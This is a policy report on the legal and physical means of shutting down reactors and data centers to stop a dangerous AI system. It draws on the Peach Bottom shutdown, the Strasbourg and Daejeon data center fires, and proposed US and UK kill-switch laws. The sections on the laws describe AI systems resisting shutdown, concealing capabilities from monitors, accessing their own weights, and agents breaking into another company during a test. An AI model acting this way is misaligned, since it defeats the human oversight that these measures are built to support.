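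Restarting took so long mainly because the order required Philadelphia Electric to show that it could run the plant safely. In its first plan, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, slow training of new operators and a culture left over from its fossil-fuel plants. NRC staff rejected the plan because it didn't address why the company had failed to find its own problems. The company then reorganized its nuclear staff and tried again. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office, found the NRC's restart decisions reasonable but said the agency needed criteria for making them.

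The commissioners finally voted 3 to 0 to let Peach Bottom restart, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Replacing the lost electricity cost the company more than the fine. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, a record at the time, and smaller fines for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) calculated that replacement power had cost about $5.9 million in April 1987 alone, though the company disputed the amount.

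Philadelphia Electric had the right to contest the order, just as Greenidge appealed New York's refusal to renew its air permit. Greenidge kept its gas plant running for more than three years during its appeal, but the NRC's order took effect when Stello issued it, so Philadelphia Electric would have had to argue its case with the reactors off.

### The legal basis for shutting a reactor

The NRC's authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the agency's own rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

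| Provision | What the NRC can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Section 161 of the Act | Issue orders about nuclear material and how reactors operate | To protect health, life or property; for nuclear material, also to promote "the common defense and security" |
| Section 186 | Revoke a license | False statements, violations, or facts that would have justified refusing the license |
| Section 108 | Suspend any license, take back fuel, or order a plant to run | Congress has declared a war or national emergency, and the step is necessary for the common defense and security |
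| 10 CFR 2.202 | Make an order effective immediately | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or a violation was willful |

Section 108 requires a declaration by Congress, so an emergency declared by the president doesn't activate it. Congress last declared war in 1942. An official who needs a reactor stopped today would therefore use an immediately effective order under 10 CFR 2.202. The company can demand a hearing and ask a judge to lift the order in the meantime, on the ground that it rests on suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence. It has to obey the order until it wins. If it refuses, the government can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and willful violation is a crime.

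The NRC also uses immediate orders for problems that don't require a shutdown. The NRC's *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately* dealt with Philadelphia Electric's practice of scramming (rapidly inserting) control rods one at a time during normal shutdowns. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009) changed the license of Exelon, a later owner of the plant.

Section 186 gives the NRC a more drastic power for cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety. It can take back a plant's nuclear material or "enter upon and operate the facility" before any hearing. The NRC would need the plant's own operators to run the reactor, because it has no spare crews and an operator's license covers only a particular plant.

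Removing a reactor's fuel is also a slow way to stop it, because someone has to shut the reactor down and cool it first. Refusing to supply new fuel is even slower, because conventional US reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months. Some small designs would go much longer. Westinghouse designed its eVinci microreactor to run for about eight years on one load of fuel.

### Whether the NRC could stop a safe reactor because of its customer

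None of the reasons in Stello's order would apply to a reactor with a good safety record and an alert crew, even if it supplied a data center where an AI system was attacking military networks. To shut it down, the NRC would probably have to rely on the phrase "common defense and security", which lawyers could read in two ways.

The broad reading combines two parts of the Act. Section 103 forbids the NRC to license a commercial reactor if it thinks the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Section 186 lets it revoke a license over facts that would have justified refusing it. If the NRC would have refused to license a reactor it knew would power an attack on the military, it could arguably revoke the license when it discovered the attack.

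The Act defines the phrase only as the common defense and security of the United States, which doesn't rule this out. Its opening section also makes the common defense and security the "paramount objective" of its policy on atomic energy. And 10 CFR 2.202 allows an immediate order when the public "interest" requires one, and that interest could cover more than radiation.

On the narrow reading, the phrase concerns dangers from nuclear material and nuclear plants. A federal appeals court took roughly this view in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), after Paul Siegel argued that a planned reactor in Florida should have protection against an attack from Cuba. The court thought Congress was concerned with things like keeping enough nuclear material for the military, preventing its loss or theft, and keeping it away from people who weren't loyal to the United States. None of these involves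 what a customer does with electricity.

Section 108 also supports the narrow reading. If the NRC could already suspend any license for general defense reasons, Congress would have had little reason to grant that power separately and limit it to declared wars and emergencies. A defender of the broad reading could plausibly reply that in wartime the NRC might need to suspend licenses across the whole industry without finding anything wrong at a particular plant. But that doesn't explain why Congress required its own declaration first.

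Two recent Supreme Court decisions make the broad reading harder to defend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency can claim a new power of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. Shutting down a safe reactor to stop a computer system would be a new power, and nothing in the Act clearly grants it.

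The narrow reading would therefore probably win in court. The NRC would have a much better case if the AI system had broken into the plant's own computers or if swings in the data center's load threatened the reactor's equipment, because it could then act on ordinary safety or security grounds. It would also have a much better case if one company owned both the reactor and the computers and was knowingly helping the attack, because it could then question whether that company was fit to hold a license.

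Even an order with a weak legal basis could stop a reactor for a while, because the company has to obey it until a judge intervenes. In an emergency, a few days might be enough for officials to get into the data center or obtain a court order against its owner. But stopping the reactor only helps if the computers depend on it, and under most nuclear deals they run on grid power.

### Who is on site

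The NRC has no switch that can stop a commercial reactor, but its rules require people who can stop one to be at the plant at all times. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a licensed operator or senior operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC added a table of minimum crews, which took effect on January 1, 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*.

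The minimum depends on the number of reactors running and the number of control rooms. Peach Bottom's two reactors share a control room. When both are running, the rules require at least these people:

| Role | Minimum number | Can work the reactor controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior operators | 2 on site, at least 1 of them in the control room | Yes |
| Operators | 3 on site | Yes |
| Armed responders | 10 on site | No |

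That makes five licensed people on every shift. At least three of them must be in the control room, one at the controls of each reactor and a senior operator with them. A plant with two reactors and two control rooms needs three senior operators and four operators, or seven people in all.

Filling five positions around the clock takes 840 hours of work a week (5 × 168). At 40 hours a week each, a plant needs at least 21 licensed people, and more to cover training, sickness and leave. Peach Bottom had 36 in 1987, so the company probably had enough operators. The rule could make sure they were present but couldn't keep them awake.

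The reactor also kept running while the operators slept. Automatic systems shut down a conventional reactor if something goes wrong, but not just because nobody is watching it. An order to shut down a reactor that is working normally needs someone in the control room who will carry it out.

NRC resident inspectors also work at each plant. Peach Bottom had three in September 1987, five months into the shutdown, according to Linville. Inspectors can enter the control room, watch the operators and report to their superiors, but they are not licensed to work the controls. During a shutdown, they could confirm within minutes that the operators had followed the order. In Alberta, the regulator had to rely on a neighbor who could hear whether Link Global's generators were running.

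The guards protect the plant from intruders and don't run the reactor. The NRC treats their lapses less severely. Guards at Peach Bottom slept on duty in 2007, and Lochbaum complains that the NRC neither fined the owner nor told it to reduce power. He considers the 1987 and 2007 cases essentially the same, since managers tolerated the sleeping both times. The difference is easier to defend if an inattentive operator is a more immediate danger than an inattentive guard. Either way, NRC officials have a lot of discretion over when a problem justifies a shutdown.

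Rule 50.54 also allows only licensed people to work the reactor's controls, and nobody may use other equipment that affects its power level without the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls. If a government wanted an external cut-off that acted directly on a reactor, the NRC would probably have to change this rule or grant an exemption. A breaker between the plant and the data center would be simpler, as long as the plant could send its power elsewhere or shut down safely.

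### Smaller crews for new reactors

Companies that design small reactors don't want to employ dozens of licensed operators for each one. If a 20 MW reactor needed 21 people, the same number as Peach Bottom, it would have about one person per megawatt, compared with one per 100 MW at the larger plant.

The NRC has long been willing to make exceptions to its rules on crew size. *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) sets out how NRC staff should judge requests for smaller crews. In 2021 the NRC accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room.

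Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC adopted Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors, in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline in a 2019 law. The rules took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Developers can apply under Part 53 or the older rules.

Part 53 replaces the fixed table with a staffing plan that each company writes and the NRC reviews. Under NRC guidance, the crew should suit the plant's design, how the company will run it and the operators' workload. The crew must also have access to engineering expertise for situations that its procedures and training don't cover. Once the NRC has approved the plan, the company must follow it until it has permanently closed the reactor and removed the fuel, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition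 of its regulations.

eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants into two classes:

- *Interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities* rely on people to take some of the actions that limit an accident. They need operators and senior operators with individual licenses, as conventional plants do.
- *Self-reliant-mitigation facilities* meet the safety criteria without any human action. They can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The company trains and tests these operators under a program that the NRC has approved, and the NRC doesn't license each one individually.

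Under both, only qualified operators may work the controls, but they may not have to be at the plant. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists reduced staffing and remote operation among the approaches that Part 53 allows. A company would still have to convince the NRC that its particular reactor was suitable. The NRC also advertises "graded" security requirements, which vary with the risk, so some of these plants may have fewer guards.

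Remote operation would change who can cut the power. An operator in a control center 500 miles away would need a way to shut the reactor down from there. That control would be an external cut-off, since it would work without help from anyone at the site. It would belong to the company that runs the reactor, so the NRC would still have to order that company to use it and wait for it to comply. If the company were independent of the data center, officials could stop the reactor without the cooperation of anyone who worked with the computers, but they would need the AI company's cooperation if it ran the reactor itself.

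A site without operators would also have fewer people who could act if remote control failed. The NRC could send inspectors into the control room at Peach Bottom and talk to the crew in person, but at an unstaffed reactor it might have to wait for a technician to arrive.

The rules for conventional plants may change too. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a "wholesale revision" of NRC regulations that President Trump ordered in 2025. His executive order set a deadline of November 2026, and the revision could change the crew table in 10 CFR 50.54.

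### Reactors planned for data centers

The small-reactor projects with the best-known technology customers mostly plan to use the grid. Google has agreed to support Hermes 2, a 50 MW reactor that Kairos Power is developing in Tennessee and aims to start in 2030. A public utility will buy the electricity. Amazon has invested in X-energy, which plans a group of 80 MW reactors in Washington State for the early 2030s. Kairos and X-energy designed their reactors before Part 53 existed.

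Other developers want to connect reactors directly to computers. In 2025 Last Energy announced plans for 30 reactors of 20 MW each in Haskell County, Texas, which would serve data centers through both private lines and the grid. The private lines would bypass the utility's breakers, so cutting the power could depend more on the reactors' operators than on the utility.

The Department of Energy and the military can authorize some reactors for their own purposes without an NRC license, and they would decide whether to shut those down. Hogan Lovells reports that the NRC has proposed letting developers reuse these agencies' design reviews and tests when they apply for a commercial license, which could bring such designs to data centers faster. The NRC can order any reactor it has licensed to shut down, whichever agency first reviewed the design.

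A lawsuit could reduce the NRC's authority over the smallest plants. In December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy sued to exempt some small reactors from NRC licensing. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license for reactors that use enough nuclear material to matter to the common defense and security, or that use it in a way that affects public health and safety. The plaintiffs say the smallest designs do neither. In 2025 the parties paused the case for settlement talks. If the plaintiffs got the exemption, the NRC would still control who may possess the fuel, but it would have no operating license to suspend for those reactors.

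## Strasbourg, 2021: who is on site and how they cut the power

When a data center in Strasbourg, France, caught fire in March 2021, its owner, the local grid company and the fire service all wanted the power off. But the site was not disconnected from the grid until 75 minutes after the first alarm, and the rest of the equipment took up to another hour and a half to lose power. The site had no general cut-off that anyone could reach, its generators started automatically, and nobody knew how long its batteries would last.

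### One guard and two technicians

The site belonged to OVH, a French cloud company now called OVHcloud. The site had four working buildings, two 20-kilovolt lines from the grid, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries. One guard and two technicians were on duty that night. The timings below come from *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, the French agency that investigates industrial accidents.

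| Time on March 10 | Event | Minutes since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | Fire alarm sounds in the guard post | 0 |
| 12:42 | OVH calls the fire service | 7 |
| 12:52 | Fire service alerts the grid company | 17 |
| 12:58 | Order to cut the site's supply | 23 |
| 12:59 | Firefighters arrive | 24 |
| 1:13 | OVH cuts backup power to the burning building | 38 |
| 1:27 | Grid company's crew arrives | 52 |
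| 1:28 | OVH cuts backup power to the other three buildings | 53 |
| 1:50 | Grid company disconnects the site | 75 |
| 2:14 | Firefighters still find current in the burning building | 99 |
| about 2:30 | Site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate | 115 |
| 3:28 | No current left on the site | 173 |

The grid company, Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux, took 52 minutes to carry out the order to cut the power. While its crew was on the way, the company was asked whether its staff could work at the substation that fed the burning building, but it refused because the substation belonged to OVH. By the time the crew arrived, the fire was too close to the site's substations, and the crew didn't get permission to disconnect the site there either. The company then cut the supply by remote control at its own substation upstream. Most of the 52 minutes therefore seem to have been spent on travel and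 on ruling out closer switches.

Cutting the grid supply first would have started the generators, so OVH staff had to disable them beforehand. They had done this in all four buildings by 1:28. The company had also called in off-duty staff who knew the electrical systems, which BEA-RI considered especially useful because there was no simple way to make the site safe.

The batteries were the last power source to stop. Nobody knew exactly how long they would run, but the grid company estimated about 20 minutes after everything else was off. That is roughly consistent with firefighters finding current at 2:14, 24 minutes after the grid cut.

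Press accounts say it took hours to cut the power, which is fair for the site as a whole. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* gives two hours. According to a post on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, which summarizes the fire service's own report, the supply was disconnected at 3:28, and even then there was current in the inverters, the part of the UPS that feeds the servers. For the grid cut, BEA-RI's time of 1:50 is more reliable, because its investigators spoke to the company that made the cut.

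The delay mattered because firefighters can't safely pour large amounts of water on live equipment. The fire service described electric arcs more than a meter long around the door of the room where the fire started. By 2:30 the whole building was burning and the fire was spreading to neighboring buildings. Nobody was hurt, but about 3.6 million websites went down.

BEA-RI concluded that staff should be able to isolate a data center from the grid without waiting for an outside company. It told OVH to write emergency procedures for cutting the power and to practice them. OVH (2022) replied that it had rewritten its procedures to cut the electricity quickly and revised its electrical documentation so firefighters could follow it. It said it was also installing remote cut-offs for each zone, so that a fire in one part of a site wouldn't interrupt service for customers in the rest.

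An orderly shutdown should be faster than the one at Strasbourg, because staff would be able to walk up to the substations. But shutting down an AI campus could still take longer, because everyone at Strasbourg was trying to help and the site was far smaller.

### Daejeon, 2025: a partial cut and an unread manual

In September 2025 a fire broke out at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving its backup batteries to the basement. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the center, had decided to move them because of a 2022 battery fire at a data center in Pangyo.

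The workers switched off the main supply at 7:09 p.m., according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police investigation reveals auxiliary power remained on during NIRS data center fire* (2025). But the servers had a second supply through the UPS, and the switch between the batteries and the UPS had apparently stayed on. The fire started at 8:16. 김 (2026) reports in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* that state auditors later found the workers had turned off only one of the eight battery racks. The racks were also still about 80 percent charged, though battery makers advise discharging them below 30 percent before they are moved.

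The center's staff did not cut power to the computer room before firefighters arrived, although their emergency manual required it, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The staff reported the fire to their superiors and called the emergency number (세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*). They also asked the firefighters to limit their use of water because they feared it would damage the computer network. Firefighters first used water at 11:13 p.m., three hours after the fire began.

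The staff would have found the manual hard to follow. The center had written instructions for battery fires in October 2024 but kept them on one official's computer, according to 김, in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. Its fire drills averaged about ten minutes and didn't cover batteries.

The firefighters didn't know the building either. In 2024 the center had refused to let fire inspectors into its computer rooms because the rooms were a security zone. A member of parliament, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025), said it took the fire service 54 minutes after dispatch to learn that batteries and servers shared a room. AI companies are also secretive about their sites, for good reasons, so an outsider unfamiliar with the electrical layout will depend on someone who knows it.

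The fire stopped 709 government systems. Restoring all of them took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

### What people on site can switch off

A data center has several devices for cutting power, and most of them cut only one source or one part of the building.

| Device | What it cuts off | What can stay on |
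|---|---|---|
| Emergency power-off button | usually one computer room, including its UPS supply | other rooms, the grid supply, the generators |
| Main breaker on the grid supply | the grid | generators and batteries |
| Breakers feeding the load centers | grid and generator power to part of the site | UPS batteries, for minutes |
| Generator stop | one generator, or a group with shared controls | the grid, other generators and batteries |
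| Battery breaker | the batteries of one UPS | every other source |

An *emergency power-off button* is the closest thing to the red switch that people imagine. Pressing it opens the breakers feeding a room and stops the UPS from supplying it, so the computers there lose power almost at once. The button doesn't affect the rest of the campus unless the designers have wired several rooms together.

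*Breakers* are more useful for a large site. In the Google design described earlier, the breakers between the medium-voltage switchgear and the load centers are downstream of both the grid and the generators, so opening them cuts the servers off from both. A 100 MW site with load centers of 3 MW each has about 33 load centers, though one breaker may feed several. At many sites staff can open these breakers from a control room, which is safer than standing in front of them.

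A *generator stop* shuts down the engine. Each generator has its own stop button, and the US standard for emergency power systems also requires a manual stop outside the generator's room or enclosure. If generators are set to start automatically when the grid fails, staff need to change that setting first, as OVH did.

*Battery isolation* separates the batteries from the equipment they feed. The cells stay charged and remain a hazard to firefighters and anyone moving them. Isolation is practical for large central units, since a 100 MW site would have 20 to 50 of them at the sizes NERC gives. With small units inside the racks, the same site would have 25,000 to 33,000, so it would be easier to cut all power upstream and wait a few minutes for the batteries to run down.

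### The US rule and why operators avoid the button

Most US states and cities enforce some version of the National Electrical Code. Its Article 645, on rooms for information technology equipment, calls for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room and a way to disconnect the room's dedicated cooling, though a single control can do both. The controls must be easy for authorized staff and emergency responders to reach in a fire. The UPS must also shut off, and its battery must disconnect from its load.

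This requirement for a kill switch has two large gaps. The first is that Article 645 is optional. It lets designers use more relaxed wiring methods, such as cables under a raised floor, if they install the disconnect and some other protections. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need the disconnect.

The other gap is an exception for "critical operations data systems", which are systems that have to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Almost any commercial data center could claim business continuity. To use the exception, the owner needs smoke detection, a suitable fire suppression system and an approved procedure for removing the power. Qualified people must also be "continuously available" to tell emergency responders how to disconnect it. In effect, the code lets an owner replace a button with trained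 people and a plan. The Strasbourg site wouldn't have qualified, since it had neither a procedure nor automatic fire suppression. (French rules applied there, so this is only a comparison.)

Operators dislike the button mainly because someone might press it by mistake. A visitor can take it for a door release, and a contractor can trip it while working on the wiring. One person's error can do a lot of damage. In 2017 British Airways stranded about 75,000 passengers after a failure at a data center near Heathrow, which its parent company blamed on an engineer who disconnected the power and then restored it in an uncontrolled way. OVH also told the French investigators that cutting the power at one of its sites directly affects thousands of customers.

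This objection is weaker for AI training, because a run can resume from its last checkpoint. If someone pressed the shutoff button by accident, the owner would lose some hours of expensive machine time, but services that other businesses rely on would keep running. A campus that serves finished models to millions of users is much more like OVH's, and its owner would have the usual reasons to avoid a single shutoff button.

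### What firefighters may order

The International Fire Code, a model code that many US states and cities adopt, lets the officer in charge at a fire or other emergency take any action reasonably necessary to protect life and property. It also lets fire officials have a building's utility service disconnected when an emergency operation requires it or to remove an immediate hazard. They don't need a court order or the owner's consent.

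At Pangyo in 2022, firefighters asked the operator to cut power to the whole building so they could use water. The operator did, which took down Kakao's messaging service, used by most South Koreans. So a fire commander can get a major data center shut down within hours, knowing that it will cause a national outage.

But firefighters rarely do the switching themselves. They depend on others for it because they aren't trained to operate high-voltage equipment. In a typical example from ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, the fire brigade controlled an electrical cabinet fire at a wastewater plant after the plant's on-call maintenance supervisor had disconnected the supply.

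These powers also apply only in certain kinds of emergency. A battery fire at an AI campus would easily qualify. A fire chief who wanted to stop a computer system that was behaving dangerously would have to argue that it was an "other emergency" threatening life or property. That phrase might cover it, but fire departments have no expertise in judging such a threat, and a chief would probably want an instruction from a mayor, governor or court first.

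### An ordinary night at an AI campus

Few people work at a data center once it is built. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors. For AI campuses, the best public figures are the numbers of permanent jobs that developers promise when they announce a site or negotiate tax breaks.

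Those figures count everyone on the payroll. As at Peach Bottom, it takes at least 4.2 people to fill one position around the clock, so dividing the figures by 4.2 gives the most people who could be on site at once if everyone worked rotating shifts.

| Site | Permanent jobs first promised | Planned power | Jobs per 100 MW | Most people on site at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | 100 | 1,000 MW | 10 | about 24 |
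| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 500 | about 2,000 MW | 25 | about 120 |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 750 | 2,450 MW | 31 | about 180 |

The number of people on site at 3 a.m. is probably much lower, because managers, office staff and many technicians work days. The figures are also promises, and a developer seeking a tax break has a reason to overstate them. Contractors who aren't in the count would raise the number, and so would construction crews. A campus that is still growing can have thousands of construction workers, though few of them know the finished electrical system.

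Only some of the people on site could cut the power:

| Who | Usual job | What they can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities technicians | run the power and cooling equipment | breakers, generators and UPS units |
| Server technicians | replace and repair computers | individual servers and racks |
| Guards | control access, patrol, call for help | nothing, except an emergency button if there is one |
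| Visiting contractors | maintain generators, batteries or switchgear | the equipment they are working on |
| Power plant operators | run the on-site turbines, engines or fuel cells | the generators and the breakers that connect them |

US workplace safety rules allow only qualified people to work on exposed live equipment, and opening large switchgear by hand can require protective clothing. A guard working alone could let officials in but couldn't safely do much else to help. At Strasbourg, two of the three people on duty were technicians, and OVH still needed help from staff at home.

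### Gas plant crews and suppliers' remote centers

Federal rules set a minimum crew for nuclear plants but not for gas plants. A large gas plant that reuses its waste heat typically employs 20 to 40 people, with a handful on site at night. The smaller turbines and piston engines that most AI campuses are buying need less attention. Utilities have long run similar machines to meet peak demand with nobody on site, starting and stopping them from a control room in another town.

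The manufacturer may also monitor the equipment. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, has a center in Atlanta that monitors machines around the world and warns their owners about faults, but the owners' operators usually decide whether to stop a turbine. Bloom Energy has centers that monitor its fuel cells around the clock and can also control them remotely. This makes sense for a site like Project Jupiter, where no on-site crew could watch thousands of small units individually.

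If Bloom has the same arrangement at Jupiter, its staff could shut down most of the campus's generation without visiting New Mexico. That would be an external cut-off, although nobody installed it for that purpose. Bloom would need a reason to use it, such as a safety fault, a request from its customer or a lawful order, and its contract would probably limit what else it could do. The customer may also restrict remote control for security reasons, which could leave Bloom able to read data from the machines but not stop them.

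An order to a supplier might still be worth trying early, because a supplier has less at stake in the computing than the campus's owner. But the supplier would lose an important customer's trust by complying, so it would probably insist on a clear legal basis.

### Whether only people on site could cut an off-grid campus

Outsiders can still turn off an off-grid campus that runs on gas. The pipeline company can close its valves, and whoever operates the generators remotely can stop them.

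It is more accurate to make the narrower claim that outsiders can remove the main source of power, but only people on site can remove all the sources quickly. After a gas cut, someone on site would have to open breakers to stop the computers before the batteries and stored fuel ran out. In Strasbourg, the grid company cut its supply remotely, but OVH's staff still had to shut down the generators. The original claim comes closest to being true for a solar campus whose owner runs all the equipment.

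The people on site may work for a company other than the AI company. When a separate firm runs the power plant, as Williams may do for Meta in Ohio, its operators can stop the generators without asking anyone in the data center. Officials would then have two crews to approach, with different employers and interests.

What any of these people would do depends heavily on their employer's instructions. Data center technicians generally follow written procedures for every switching operation and get approval first, because an unplanned one can take customers' systems offline. If an official called at night, whoever answered would almost certainly phone a manager before touching a breaker. US workplace safety rules require many employers to have an emergency plan, which must cover staff who stay behind to run or shut down critical equipment before they evacuate. These plans are for fires and similar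 dangers, and employers have no duty to add a procedure for stopping an AI system.

A company could, at little cost, name the person on each shift who may cut the power, say whose order that person should accept, and hold a drill a few times a year. At Daejeon, the instruction to cut the power had existed for almost a year before the fire, but the people on duty had never received it.

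## The AI Kill Switch Act and the British last-resort powers amendment

In the summer of 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed ways to shut down dangerous AI systems. The American bill would make an AI company stop its own model if the government ordered it to. The British proposal would let a minister shut down a whole data center, and let officials turn it off themselves if its operator broke the rules.

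Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, sponsors the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). His July 13 draft gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP) from Leeds, wrote the British text, new clause 12 (NC12), as an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

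### Who each proposal covers

The US bill applies to a company that meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that includes one.
- It makes that system available to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. DHS would have to update the definitions every year.

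It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally. A company that sells nothing is outside the bill, however powerful its model. But if a company qualifies because of a model it sells and keeps a stronger one for its own researchers, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That seems to include the internal model if it cost enough to develop. The company's lawyers could argue that the three tests apply to each model separately, so a model that nobody outside the company can use isn't covered.

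The first reading fits the wording of the duty better. DHS could also settle the question by rule, because it must consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security.

The bill is also weak on training. It requires companies to be able to stop "inference", which means running a finished model, but it doesn't mention stopping a training run. The more general duty to be able to "shut down" the technology might cover training, but a campus that only trains models could still fall outside the clearest part of the bill.

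NC12 covers data centers and the AI systems in them. It takes its definition of a data center from the cybersecurity rules that the government's bill would amend. Those rules would apply to medium and large sites that serve other companies and to very large sites that a company runs for itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Campuses as big as Abilene or Project Jupiter would presumably qualify.

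Sobel's text has a larger gap for internal models than Lieu's. The emergency must come from an AI system that is "used or deployed", which NC12 defines as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. If an unreleased model broke into a hospital's computers, the minister couldn't use the last-resort power. The gap seems to be an oversight, since NC12's equipment rules do apply to data centers used for training.

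A later version in the House of Lords appears to fix this. Its explanatory statement in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* refers to shutting down a data center used for "the training, deployment or operation of AI systems". Only the separate power to stop an individual AI system still depends on how widely that system is deployed.

The US approach reaches further because an order to a company could stop its model at every site where the company runs it, whereas a British minister could shut down only data centers in Britain. Sobel's examples in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, include the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a National Health Service supplier, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments. Shutting down a British data center would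 help against attacks like these only if the attacker's AI system was running there.

### What would trigger an order

Under the US bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security first has to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any one of four events is enough:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
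- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission.

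Only the second requires harm, so DHS could act before anyone was hurt if it had evidence that a company had lost control of its model. But the event must already have happened, so a credible warning that it was about to happen wouldn't be enough for an order.

NC12 sets a much higher bar for severity. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer system, and that this poses a "catastrophic risk". The definition covers large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. In the Commons, Sobel linked this to the high-impact threshold in Britain's national risk register, but NC12 doesn't mention the register.

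Under the British amendment, a minister could act before a catastrophe, but only after a system had been compromised. If an AI company reported that its model was ignoring instructions but hadn't yet broken into anything, DHS could probably act under Lieu's bill, while a British minister would have to argue that the data center's own systems were already compromised.

Supporters of NC12 think the possible harm justifies such a power. ControlAI quotes Sobel telling The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, argued in the same debate that people must be able to switch such systems off and currently can't.

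An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it could be to apply the US definitions. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu's bill might not cover this attack, though it sounds like the kind of event a kill switch is for. The attack began in a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing".

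DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company were no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had an argument against an order. Congress could remove that argument by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test. The attack strengthens the case for such a bill, but it probably didn't prompt the drafting, since Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days after the date on Lieu's text.

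### Equipment and drills

DHS would have 90 days after the US bill became law to require companies to maintain a shutdown capability. A company would need to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. When writing the rule, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version.

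The bill doesn't mention electricity, generators or breakers, and it doesn't require an external cut-off, so a company could comply using only software. Software controls are a reasonable way to handle most incidents, because stopping one model leaves the rest of a data center running. They are weakest for the incidents that worry people most, such as a system "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", which the bill counts as a loss of control. A company whose software controls had failed would need another way to stop the computers.

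Within 180 days, DHS would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards. It could use them to recommend cutting power, but companies could ignore the recommendation.

NC12 is more useful on this point. If the minister made regulations to create the last-resort powers, those regulations would have to cover four things:

- the technical equipment a data center needs to comply with a shutdown order;
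- secure channels through which the minister can send the order;
- regular emergency exercises;
- a review after any shutdown, with an incident report and steps to prevent a repeat, before the site can restart.

The exercises address one of the problems at Daejeon, where the staff on duty had never received the instruction to cut the power. Secure channels would help staff tell a real order from a fake one. NC12 leaves the choice of equipment to the regulations, so it doesn't guarantee an external cut-off. The regulations could require a breaker that officials can open from outside, or just a switch for the site's own staff.

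The equipment duty also depends on the minister. Under NC12, regulations "may" create the last-resort powers, so a government that disliked the idea could leave the clause unused.

Sobel told the Commons that the cost would be minimal, a small investment at "a handful of data centres", some of which already had the equipment. That looks optimistic, because NC12 defines an AI system so broadly that most large data centers probably run one, and a site with many generators and batteries needs more than one switch. His claim that a single major incident could cost far more than the equipment is more plausible, though nobody knows how likely such an incident is.

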